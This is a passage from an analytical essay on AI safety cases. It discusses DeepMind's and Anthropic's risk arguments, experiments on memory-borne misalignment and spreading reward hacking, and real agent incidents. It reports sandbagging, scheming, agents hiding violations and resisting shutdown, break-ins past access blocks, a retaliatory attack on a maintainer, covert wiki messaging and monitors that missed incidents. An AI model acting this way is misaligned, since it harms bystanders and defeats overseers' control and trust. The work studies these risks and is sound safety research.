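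The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also the agent framework, tools and long-term memory around it. They drew up their own description of a deployed system, with a memory store as one of eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model. That criticism is fair about memory but too strong about tools, since the models had tools and could edit their own settings. Barrett and colleagues argued that single-session tests miss awareness that builds up across sessions, and that prompts and documents could also supply some of that awareness. A deployed agent might then need less skill of its own than DeepMind assumed.

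The reviewers also counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests, because nine of them essentially test whether the model notices that a settings file needs changing.

DeepMind's headline claim was that a model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the argument covered only harm through scheming. The paper didn't define severe harm, and it was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't establish whether the case had supported the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research.

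Barrett and colleagues challenged the comparison with employees by pointing to accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both changes got through without anyone hiding anything. This weakens DeepMind's first premise, because a saboteur could make a similar change and pass it off as a mistake. Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike, though, because its loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

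They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the skills on DeepMind's own tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. A model might also have *sandbagged*, or deliberately done badly, and Phuong and colleagues had acknowledged that they took no measures against this.

These criticisms don't show that the models could scheme, and the reviewers didn't claim that they do. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument explicitly and releasing the tests. Mary Phuong clarified the intended main claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review contains no reply from DeepMind.

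### How an inability argument expires

DeepMind's argument rests on its models' lack of skill, so it doesn't need them to be passive, and it probably didn't need the 2025 models to be stateless. It can still fail for a better model, because models can gain the missing skills during ordinary training. A company knows when it has removed a product limit, but it finds out about new skills only by testing again.

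DeepMind applied its case only to the tested models and their immediate successors. Barrett and colleagues thought the case needed a clearer explanation of what would invalidate it, because developers are working on the abilities that would undermine it. An agent that understands its surroundings and plans creatively is more useful to customers but also better equipped to scheme. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

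Google repeated most of the tests before releasing its next major model. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the model solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google called this part of its assessment exploratory, but if the model had been more skilled, Google would have needed another reason not to worry about the deception.

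Later tests suggest that companies can't just assume their models have no inclination to scheme. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehavior in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes tests of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in which more capable models showed more scheming behavior. These were simulations, and some of Apollo's tests strongly pushed the model toward a goal, so the rates don't directly show how often models would scheme in ordinary use.

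Google has planned for a time when it can no longer argue that its models are unable to scheme. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, sets a "tracked" capability level for models with enough awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches that level, Google has to assess the remaining risk periodically. These assessments may consider the model's inclinations and Google's defenses. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

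In 2025, Google had given almost the same definition for an exploratory "critical" level. The 2026 framework requires a safety case for a critical level but not for a tracked one. The first Gemini model capable enough to invalidate the inability argument would therefore get a risk assessment, but not necessarily a new safety case.

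## Anthropic's risk reports of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's safety case probably didn't need its 2025 models to be stateless. It is less clear whether Anthropic's reports on its Claude models depended on statelessness, because in February 2026 the company added a premise that little can pass unnoticed from one session to another. In these reports, Anthropic estimates what it first called *sabotage risk*, the risk that a Claude model, acting by itself inside an organization, will do something that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might spoil safety research or run copies of itself without permission.

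### The pilot's three claims

Anthropic published the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on October 28, 2025. The report describes itself as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. Holden Karnofsky, one of the report's four authors, had thought in 2012 that advanced AI would by default display its plans and leave people to carry them out, but the model he was assessing in 2025 could carry out plans itself.

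Anthropic (2025) made three claims about this model, Claude Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially if it has to act alone for more than tens of minutes.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even if someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that are stable across interactions.

The claims about reliability and hiding are inability arguments. Anthropic supported the reliability claim partly with ordinary mistakes, such as errors in two-digit arithmetic and attempts to receive payments at account numbers the model had made up. To test how well Opus 4 could hide its aims, researchers gave it an ordinary task and a secret harmful one at the same time. Whenever the model wrote out its reasoning, it mentioned the secret task. The model had tools in this test, so the result didn't depend on passivity.

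The claim about stable goals is mainly about training rather than memory, since a goal in the weights persists without saved notes. However, Anthropic cautioned that Opus 4 might still take clearly misaligned actions in "rare isolated contexts". Such cases stay isolated only if nothing carries the aim into other sessions, and the pilot report has no separate section on what would prevent this carryover.

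Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible". It based this rating on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and some monitoring and security, though these were incomplete. It wrote that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these "pillars" became much weaker. It thought its evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that need long, reliable and hidden effort, but less so about harms that a single action could cause.

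Anthropic also wrote that the pilot report was not "load-bearing" under its policy. The term referred to the report as a whole, not to a premise. Opus 4 was below the level of ability at which the policy would require such a report.

### Why trouble should stay in one session

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, which the company's staff used heavily to write code and generate data, in some settings without a human operator. Anthropic's separate *Sabotage Risk Report* gives nearly the same argument about sabotage. Both have a new section on constraints that limit how far plans and misalignment can spread.

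The section matters most for what Anthropic calls *context-dependent misalignment*, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of situations but doesn't pursue or hide it elsewhere. A model with a *coherent* misaligned goal, by contrast, pursues it across many situations. Anthropic considered its case against the context-dependent kind somewhat weaker, because that case depends more on which situations the testers try. It relied on its safeguards, including the limits on spread, to manage the remaining risk.

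The argument has five steps:

1. A session comes across unusual information that gives it a dangerous aim.
2. The session is very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window.
3. It therefore has to pass its aim to other sessions. It could edit shared code or send internal messages, but these are plain text, which automated monitoring or employees may see.
4. If the information reaches hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one human operator will probably come across it.
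5. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so people can probably stop the spread in time.

Anthropic added that the first attempt to spread an aim might fail, or might cause erratic behavior that is easy to notice.

The chance that someone notices the problem depends heavily on how many sessions it affects. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 1% chance of noticing it in any one affected session, independently of the others. The chance that someone has noticed is then about 10% after ten sessions and about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) after 300. If the chance per session is 0.1%, the chance after 300 sessions is only 26%. The premise is therefore much stronger against an aim that has to spread widely than against one that needs a few helpers, and it weakens as more sessions run unwatched.

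### What is left of statelessness

The agents in these reports aren't stateless. They work on shared code, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can continue a job too long for the context window by compacting what came before. Anthropic applied its premise to these long jobs too, because the information still has to pass from one input to the next.

Anthropic claimed that a dangerous aim or plan is unlikely to carry over widely between sessions without someone noticing, not that nothing carries over. The claim depends on the network being stateless, as did Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reply about hidden plans. An aim that arises in one session can reach others only through something outside the network, where people can look for it.

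The premise therefore still holds for products that, unlike early chatbots, keep information between conversations, as long as people can read what is stored and a person or an automated system checks it. It would fail if the model learned online or had memory that people couldn't read.

A model could also avoid the need for messages by working out the same plan from scratch in every session. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was probably too weak at reasoning without written thoughts to do this often and consistently for a complex plan without leaving clear evidence. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to send complex plans to other instances in hidden codes. It expected this limit to hold even within a single user's session that used memory, compressed context or helper agents. Anthropic did consider memory, then, but its argument relied on the model's lack of skill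 and might not hold for a better model.

Another difficulty is that the trigger might not be rare. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubted that misalignment is much less dangerous when it depends on context than when it is pervasive. The trigger might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a great deal to gain. Many sessions could then meet the same trigger separately, so the aim wouldn't have to spread between them.

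### What Anthropic changed in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the company gave only to selected customers. Much of the section on spread repeats the February wording, but the argument differs in several places:

| Step | February, Claude Opus 4.6 | April, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **One session by itself** | Very unlikely to have the means for a catastrophe within a single context window | Sentence dropped |
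| **Passing an aim to other sessions** | Only through plain text that monitors or employees may see | Through text, though the text might be unreadable or the channel unmonitored; Anthropic considers this risk low |
| **Spread to hundreds of instances over a few days** | A human operator would probably come across it | A human operator or safety researcher would probably come across it |
| **Conclusion** | People could probably stop the spread in time | The risk is limited where an attack takes days or the damage is recoverable |
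| **Channels outside the company** | Mentions only posts that users make at the model's request | Adds communication between agents on the open internet |

The most important change is the dropped sentence, which in February explained why a misaligned session would need help from others. Without it, the section offers little reassurance about a session that could do severe damage alone. Anthropic gave no reason for the change and may only have been tidying the text. But elsewhere in the update, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions it was worried about, and that it couldn't rule out any of its risk pathways solely by limits on what the model could access.

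Anthropic gave three reasons for judging the risk from outside channels to be low. First, Mythos Preview was not very widely deployed. Second, if misalignment spread outside the company and then came back in, the model's actions would still face the same oversight. Third, using outside channels to plan a way around that oversight seemed to require more care and strategic skill than the model usually showed. Limited deployment is the easiest of these conditions to change, because a company can release a model more widely without retraining it.

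Statelessness also matters to a calculation elsewhere in the update. Anthropic argued that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, which gives people more than one chance to find out. Suppose there are *n* good opportunities, and the model attacks at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

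The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* is 1/*n*. That maximum is 44% with three opportunities and falls toward 37% as the number of opportunities grows. So even at this rate, the model is more likely to attack either never or at least twice than exactly once.

Independence is a reasonable assumption when sessions start blank and share no records, because the model in one session has no direct way of knowing what happened in the others. Anthropic made an exception for attacks that discourage later ones by changing the model's weights or prompts. A shared memory of earlier sessions could also make decisions in different sessions depend on one another, which would weaken this calculation even if the weights never changed.

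Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It was less confident than before that the model wouldn't attempt sabotage, because Mythos Preview was more capable and sometimes ignored instructions in order to get around obstacles. It thought the remaining risk from context-dependent misalignment came from changes in how staff used the model, such as heavy use of an agent framework that they hadn't tried yet. A framework that gave many agents a shared memory could be one such change.

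### The August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic now divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, none specifically about spread between sessions.

Anthropic still claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to hide their reasoning and actions. It also claims that harm from undetected context-dependent misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe. It makes separate arguments for the safeguards in the cases of reversible threats, irreversible threats and use outside the company. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in the April update when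 it limited its conclusion about spread to slow attacks and recoverable damage.

Limited spread is no longer one of the named main claims, but Anthropic may not have given up the reasoning, which could still support the claim about safeguards. In thezvi's summary of the case for reversible threats, a model would have to think about an attack a great deal to succeed even once, and would therefore get caught at least once. This argument keeps the February idea that a catastrophe takes many steps that people could notice, but it would apply equally if all the steps happened in one long session.

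### The shared notebook

Anthropic also described a case in which an attitude did spread between agents. The fullest account is in 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers asked several autonomous agents, which collaborated through a shared notebook, to find training data that could easily cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent expressed discomfort about evading safety monitoring and recorded its reluctance in the notebook. Other agents followed its example, and together they refused the task.

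After three days, a human supervisor noticed that the work was going more slowly than expected, investigated, and found the refusal. Anthropic called the episode concerning and wrote that such a pattern could cause more serious problems if it became widespread.

The agents' objection was fairly benign, since they were refusing to help something dangerous get past reviewers. But it spread by the process Anthropic had described in February, in which something unusual arises in one agent's work and reaches others through shared text. The case also somewhat supports the claim that people would notice, because a person found out within a few days and the cause was in text they could read.

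The support is limited, though. The supervisor noticed because the work had slowed down, not because anyone had spotted the note. A refusal is noticeable because it stops work, but other attitudes might not. Three days is also close to the "few days" that Anthropic had allowed for most catastrophes to become irreversible. This was one team of agents, so the case can't show how quickly people would notice something spreading through hundreds of sessions across a company.

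In another case from the report, Anthropic gave several Mythos 5 agents math problems and accidentally put them in an environment where they shared files, tools and a limited number of calls to outside services. According to 凤凰网, agents shut down others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic didn't explain how the agents did this. The agents affected one another by competing for resources, so a premise about the spread of plans and aims covers only some of the ways sessions can interact.

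### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. 凤凰网 reported that the company cited greater overall uncertainty about how the models behave in cybersecurity settings. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its eight claims alone supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution. None of these accounts connects the new rating to memory or to the shared notebook.

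The incidents are still relevant to whether people would notice a problem within days. One of the four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates from January, and the company identified it only after finding an overlooked set of transcripts in August. The comparison isn't exact, because these were evaluations rather than everyday work in which an employee is waiting for a result. But some everyday work also runs without an operator, and the February argument is less reassuring about that work.

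### What METR's reviews add

METR, the evaluation group that grew out of ARC Evals, reviewed three of the four assessments. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6 as people were using it then. It would be weaker evidence if Anthropic later gave the model a large shared memory, because aims could then spread in ways that the earlier use hadn't tested.

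*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August argument on behalf of METR. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's check. This kind of review can find gaps in the argument about employees noticing problems, but it can't independently test how often they notice them.

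### Removing the limit on spread

In February, Anthropic wrote that four sets of findings were all "load-bearing" for most risk pathways: its expectations before training, and its findings about the model's alignment, Anthropic's safeguards, and the model's capabilities. It discussed limited spread under safeguards, so limited spread was part of a load-bearing finding, but Anthropic didn't list it separately. In April, it graded the factors that reduce risk on each of six pathways as weak or moderate, and again didn't list limited spread separately.

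To apply the removal test, suppose that aims and plans could pass freely between sessions without anyone noticing, and keep the rest of the February argument:

| Part of the argument | Effect |
|---|---|
| The model has no coherent dangerous goal | Almost none, since this is about what training put into the weights |
| Context-dependent misalignment stays contained | Clearly weaker, since a rare failure could become common |
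| The model can't carry out long, complex plans | Somewhat weaker, since sessions could share a detailed plan |
| The model won't do slightly worse work across many safety projects | Little direct effect, since each session could do this without a plan |

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 would need more long-term agency than it had shown to copy itself and survive outside the company, especially if its instances didn't share a detailed plan. For the many small acts in the last row, Anthropic relied mainly on its other evidence about the model's goals and abilities.

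The February case therefore depended on limited spread for its argument about dangerous aims that arise only in certain situations. Without this premise, Anthropic would have had a weaker reason to call the risk very low, though it would still have had its evidence against coherent goals. This is some evidence against the view that only public reassurance ever relied on statelessness. But the premise relied on the network being stateless, and Anthropic wrote it for agents that could already carry information between sessions.

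These reports relied much less on passivity. Anthropic wrote in February that sabotage would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people always closely reviewed their work. If models instead did such work routinely with very little oversight, as senior employees do, it considered sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and the monitoring. Opus 4.6 already worked without an operator in some settings, so Anthropic couldn't use the first description and had to argue from the model's goals, its abilities and the company's safeguards.

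The claims about ability may be the first to fail. In the pilot, Anthropic could point to a model that often made clear errors after tens of minutes of work. In February it described a model that could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, and in April one that could do many that would take hours or days, though neither was fully reliable. In August, according to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. Most of the February argument about spread would also fail, because a model that could work out complex plans without writing them down, or hide them in ordinary text, could coordinate its sessions without leaving anything for people to notice.

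## What experiments and incidents show once agents remember and act

In February 2026 Anthropic had to estimate how likely an aim was to spread unnoticed between sessions. Researchers have since measured how memory and shared records change what agents do, and agents have caused trouble on real systems. This evidence helps show whether statelessness and passivity prevented harm in practice, which is possible even if no published argument relied on them.

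### Mistakes that come from ordinary memories

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a kind of failure with the example of an AI office assistant at a medical practice. The assistant keeps notes on a diabetic patient's treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. Nobody has attacked the system, and the assistant has no hidden aim. A stateless assistant can't fail in this way, because the first patient's details would never be in its input.

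The tests covered two types of agent. Office assistants handled messages for a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar, and in real mailboxes from the energy company Enron. The other agents ran on OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw, both of which have access to their owner's files and passwords.

Counting an assistant's mistakes over time would be misleading, because its incoming messages change too. Enron's emails, for example, became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore kept the test questions the same and varied only the memory:

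1. They filled the assistant's memory with the first messages in the stream and then froze it.
2. They asked 40 fixed questions without letting the assistant save anything new.
3. They put the same questions to the same model with no memory.
4. They repeated the test with 200 more messages in memory each time.

A violation counted as caused by memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the memory. In the two simulated offices, memory designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30–50%. A design that favored recent messages often stayed between 10% and 20%, with no clear rise. The Enron rates were lower but followed the same pattern.

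The researchers also shuffled the messages, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. Violations still rose with the amount stored, although one design did much better after the full shuffle. So what the assistants had stored mattered more than the order it arrived in.

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose questions that at least one memory design had failed in a pilot. A random set of questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure also leaves out cases where memory turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. But in a separate comparison, assistants with memory committed more violations overall than those without it, so the benefits probably didn't cancel out the harm.

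The researchers planted dummy passwords and gave the OpenClaw and SecLaw agents 20 routine programming tasks. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes to the agents' memory. In all seven combinations of model and program, the agents exposed passwords more often as the notes grew longer. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, but these rates are imprecise because they represent only two and six failures in 20 tasks. No agent flagged the unsafe behavior.

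The notes were in plain text, as advocates of readable memory recommend, but a person reading them would have found little wrong with most of them. Software may do better. Before the office assistants answered, a program checked what they had retrieved. It caught 97–98% of the violations caused by memory, but judging by its other scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

### An aim that passes to a later session

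Redwood Research warned in 2025 that a rare misaligned aim could spread through memory, but it knew of no clear examples. In October 2026, Das, Tay and colleagues tested part of that process in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, using 20 scenarios and 11 models.

Each run had two sessions. In the first, the researchers instructed an agent to be misaligned but withheld something it needed to act on its aim, such as a permission. The agent could save notes. In the second, an agent was given a normal prompt, an unrelated task and whatever the first had lacked. Only the notes carried over between sessions. A run counted as a success if the first agent saved the aim in its notes and the second carried it out.

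In one scenario, the agent works at a bank's fraud desk, and the files show that a flagged customer has just moved abroad. With normal prompts in both sessions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not freeze the innocent customer's account in any of eight runs. When the first session had a misaligned prompt, the model froze the account in the second session in seven of eight runs.

The spread succeeded in 71% of undefended runs across the 156 scenario-model combinations that the researchers used to compare defenses. Across all 20 scenarios, the average for ten models was 58%. The eleventh, Claude Fable 5, could be tested on only five scenarios because its provider's filters blocked the rest. The prompts in these runs stated the aim outright and sometimes hinted at passing it on. When the prompt described only what the agent valued, without telling it to do anything harmful, the average fell to 18%. Defenses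 such as screening the notes or removing the memory tool reduced the spread but did not stop it.

The study measured how an aim spreads, not where it comes from. When the first agent had a normal prompt, no later agent pursued the harmful goal in any scenario. The chance of harm by this route is

P(harm) = P(an aim arises) × P(a session saves it and a later one acts on it | it arises)

and Das and colleagues measured only the second factor. If one session in 10,000 developed such an aim, a second factor of 18% would give one harmful act for about every 56,000 sessions. If the aim arose once in ten million sessions, the figure would be one in 56 million. The researchers also searched for prompts that made the spread succeed, so even the 18% doesn't describe ordinary use. They claim only that the spread can happen.

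It isn't clear that the later agents adopted the aim as their own. They attempted the harmful act in 72% of runs where the opportunity was present, but also in 32% of runs where it was absent or unsuitable. An agent with a plan would presumably have waited for a suitable opportunity. It seems more accurate to say that the agents followed an instruction they found in a trusted file, though a customer whose account is frozen is harmed either way.

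Some aims lasted even when the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew substantially, the note remained almost as effective as at the start. The other three cases, where it lost its effect, were the most harmful. In one of them, the agent in an intervening session recognized the note as malicious and saved a warning for later sessions, which shows that memory can pass on corrections as well as aims.

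Das and colleagues also cite OpenAI reports of models that wrote unauthorized instructions into the summaries they use to continue long jobs, including instructions to conceal mistakes. These reports are closer to evidence about where such notes come from, but hiding a mistake in the current job is very different from having a lasting aim.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also influence one another while they work, as Anthropic's agents did through their shared notebook. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

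The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code specially to pass the test, which its instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Some of the results depend on that record and others don't:

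| Situation | Share that cheated | Does it need shared or stored information? |
|---|---|---|
| A lone agent reads that code passing the tests counts as accepted | 44%, against 6% of agents without that sentence | No |
| An agent sees a teammate's accepted cheat | 94%, against 4% of those who saw only honest work | Yes, a shared record |
| An agent in a network of 256 has a cheating neighbor | 44%, against 2% of agents without one | Yes, a view of the neighbors' work |
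| An agent starts a new problem in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat | 70%, against 32% after seeing an empty record | Only the context of one session |
| A fresh agent starts the new problem with the earlier agent's notes | 39%, against 32% | Yes, but the gap is small enough to be chance |

One sentence about how the tests worked was enough to make many agents cheat when working alone, so cheating required neither memory nor other agents. The shared record led nearly all agents to cheat. Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they could see.

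The last two rows bear most directly on statelessness. Starting a fresh session removed most of the carry-over, even though the new agent had its predecessor's notes. This is good evidence that starting fresh prevents some bad habits from spreading to new work. It may prevent less when the work repeats. When agents saw an accepted cheat for the same problem in a record that presented it as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 copied it.

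One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. So sharing a record can spread cheating very quickly, but the experiments don't show that it makes agents keep cheating afterward.

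### Four incidents and the tasks behind them

The experiments used simulated systems. In 2026, agents also acted against real people and organizations, and the records of what they were working on help explain why.

An OpenClaw agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent's immediate task was to get code accepted. The paper's short account mentions no instruction to attack anyone, but an OpenClaw agent also follows a stored persona and rules, which could have encouraged it to fight back.

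**Australia's Medicare portal.** On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks, entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service, and read and wrote files there, according to the AI Incident Database. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI notified the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach.

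**Claude in security tests.** In each of the four incidents that contributed to Anthropic's higher risk rating in August, a Claude model had been given an exercise to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic found that the models pursued only the assigned exercise and did not coordinate with other agents or try to evade oversight. It attributed the break-ins to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

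The Claude models behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 realized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the episode. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took these statements at face value. When researchers later edited the record to make the real internet more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but generally kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

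Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class and later to move him up a waiting list. The assistant canceled a stranger's reservation. The harm was small, but it resulted from a private user's everyday request, whereas the Medicare and Claude cases happened during companies' own training or testing.

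### Agents that made their own shared memory

An agent that can act may be able to create a memory nobody gave it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Their assigned task was to complete a benchmark of hacking ability (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Das and colleagues describe how agents in separate test runs left messages on an internal service, which later agents read and built on.

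Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found OpenAI agents using a public German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions for the others.

These cases weaken any safety argument that assumes sessions can't communicate because the system has no memory feature. A plain chatbot can leave a message only in its reply to the user, but an agent with write access can also leave one in a wiki, a code repository or a shared folder. Early chatbots stayed stateless partly because they were passive, so giving models tools weakened both limits.

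### Self-started aims or overreach

In all four incidents, the agent was doing a task that a person had assigned or at least set in motion. Three look like plain overreach, in which the agent pursued the task by means its user or developer would have rejected. The matplotlib case is harder to classify. The attack served the goal of getting the code accepted, but retaliating against a critic is further from that task than bypassing an access block is from answering a research question. The wiki agents' efforts to preserve their messages are also ambiguous, since the messages may only have been helping them with their tasks.

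The clearest signs of agents acting on their own motives come from simulations. In a scenario by Lynch and colleagues, the project lead at a fictional AI lab has overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action in one run. The other ten models hid none in their 200 runs, though most of them often interfered openly.

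Even here, the researchers supplied part of the motive, because they wrote the message history from which the agent learned of its earlier objections. They were also looking for failures, and Gemini mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. The scenario shows that a model may secretly override a decision it disagrees with, but it gives little idea of how often such disagreements arise on real jobs.

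Agents probably pursue self-started aims more often than the record of real incidents shows, because an agent that hides its purpose is harder to catch than one that clumsily gets past an access block. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as its four. That is reassuring, but an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

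So far, the harm that agents have done outside simulations is mostly overreach, which fits only part of the classic argument. As the argument predicts, agents gained unauthorized access because it helped with their goals. They didn't need a strange or secret goal to do so. But there is no good evidence that they tried to keep this access for later use, and without that, the argument can't explain how a security breach would lead to a lasting loss of control.

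### What passivity blocked

Leaving every action to a person would have interrupted all four incidents. The man who wanted a fitness class would have had to cancel the stranger's booking himself, and the owner of the OpenClaw agent would have had to publish the attack. The other part of passivity, waiting for a request, would have changed little because these agents already had tasks.

| Harm | If sessions started blank | If a person had to carry out each action |
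|---|---|---|
| One patient's details reach another | Prevented | Less likely, if the person checks the reply before sending it |
| A planted aim passes to a later session | Prevented, unless the aim passes through shared files | The person could refuse to carry it out |
| An agent copies a teammate's cheat | Not prevented if the record is part of the task | Not prevented, since the cheat is in the code itself |
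| An agent breaks into a system during a task | Little effect on the Claude cases, each of which happened within single runs | Prevented, unless the person goes along with it |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, explain the value of passivity in terms of errors. A model without tools that misreads an instruction produces a wrong sentence, but if it has tools, the same misreading can change data or permissions. Passivity would also have stopped a model with a secret aim from acting on it directly, though the model could still have tried to persuade its user. Passivity was a better barrier against overreach, because an agent that merely goes too far has no reason to deceive the person who must approve its next step.

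Even requiring a person to approve every step only helps if that person pays attention. Each Claude run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an approver would probably have become careless. The evaluators also believed the exercise was offline, so they might have approved the first attacks on real systems.

While chatbots were passive, their lack of skill was sometimes what kept people safe. A model as clumsy as the GPT-4 that ARC tested could have done little damage to a government portal, whether or not a person controlled its actions. Passivity mattered much more as a safeguard once models were skilled enough to get past access controls, but by then companies were selling agents because customers wanted systems that could act.

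## Whether risk estimates moved when agents and memory arrived

Forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe should have jumped once companies sold agents with memory if they had assumed AI would stay passive and stateless, and hardly moved if they had expected such agents. Researchers were collecting these estimates before ChatGPT came out, so we can compare answers from before and after. The comparison is rough, though, because these estimates, like Carlsmith's, already include the chance that agents will arrive.

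### How much an estimate can rise

If agents have a chance *a* of arriving, and catastrophe has a chance *r* with them and *s* without them, a forecaster's estimate beforehand is

*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Once agents exist, the estimate becomes *r*, the risk with agents. If *a*, the earlier probability that agents would arrive, is 90%, *r* is 10%, and *s*, the risk without agents, is zero, the estimate rises from 9% to 10%, an increase of one ninth. This is the largest possible increase for these values of *a* and *r*, because any risk without agents would have made the earlier estimate higher.

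The table shows the largest possible increase for three forecasters who all think catastrophe is 5% likely if agents arrive:

| Earlier chance of agents | Estimate before | Estimate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% | Fivefold |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | Twofold |
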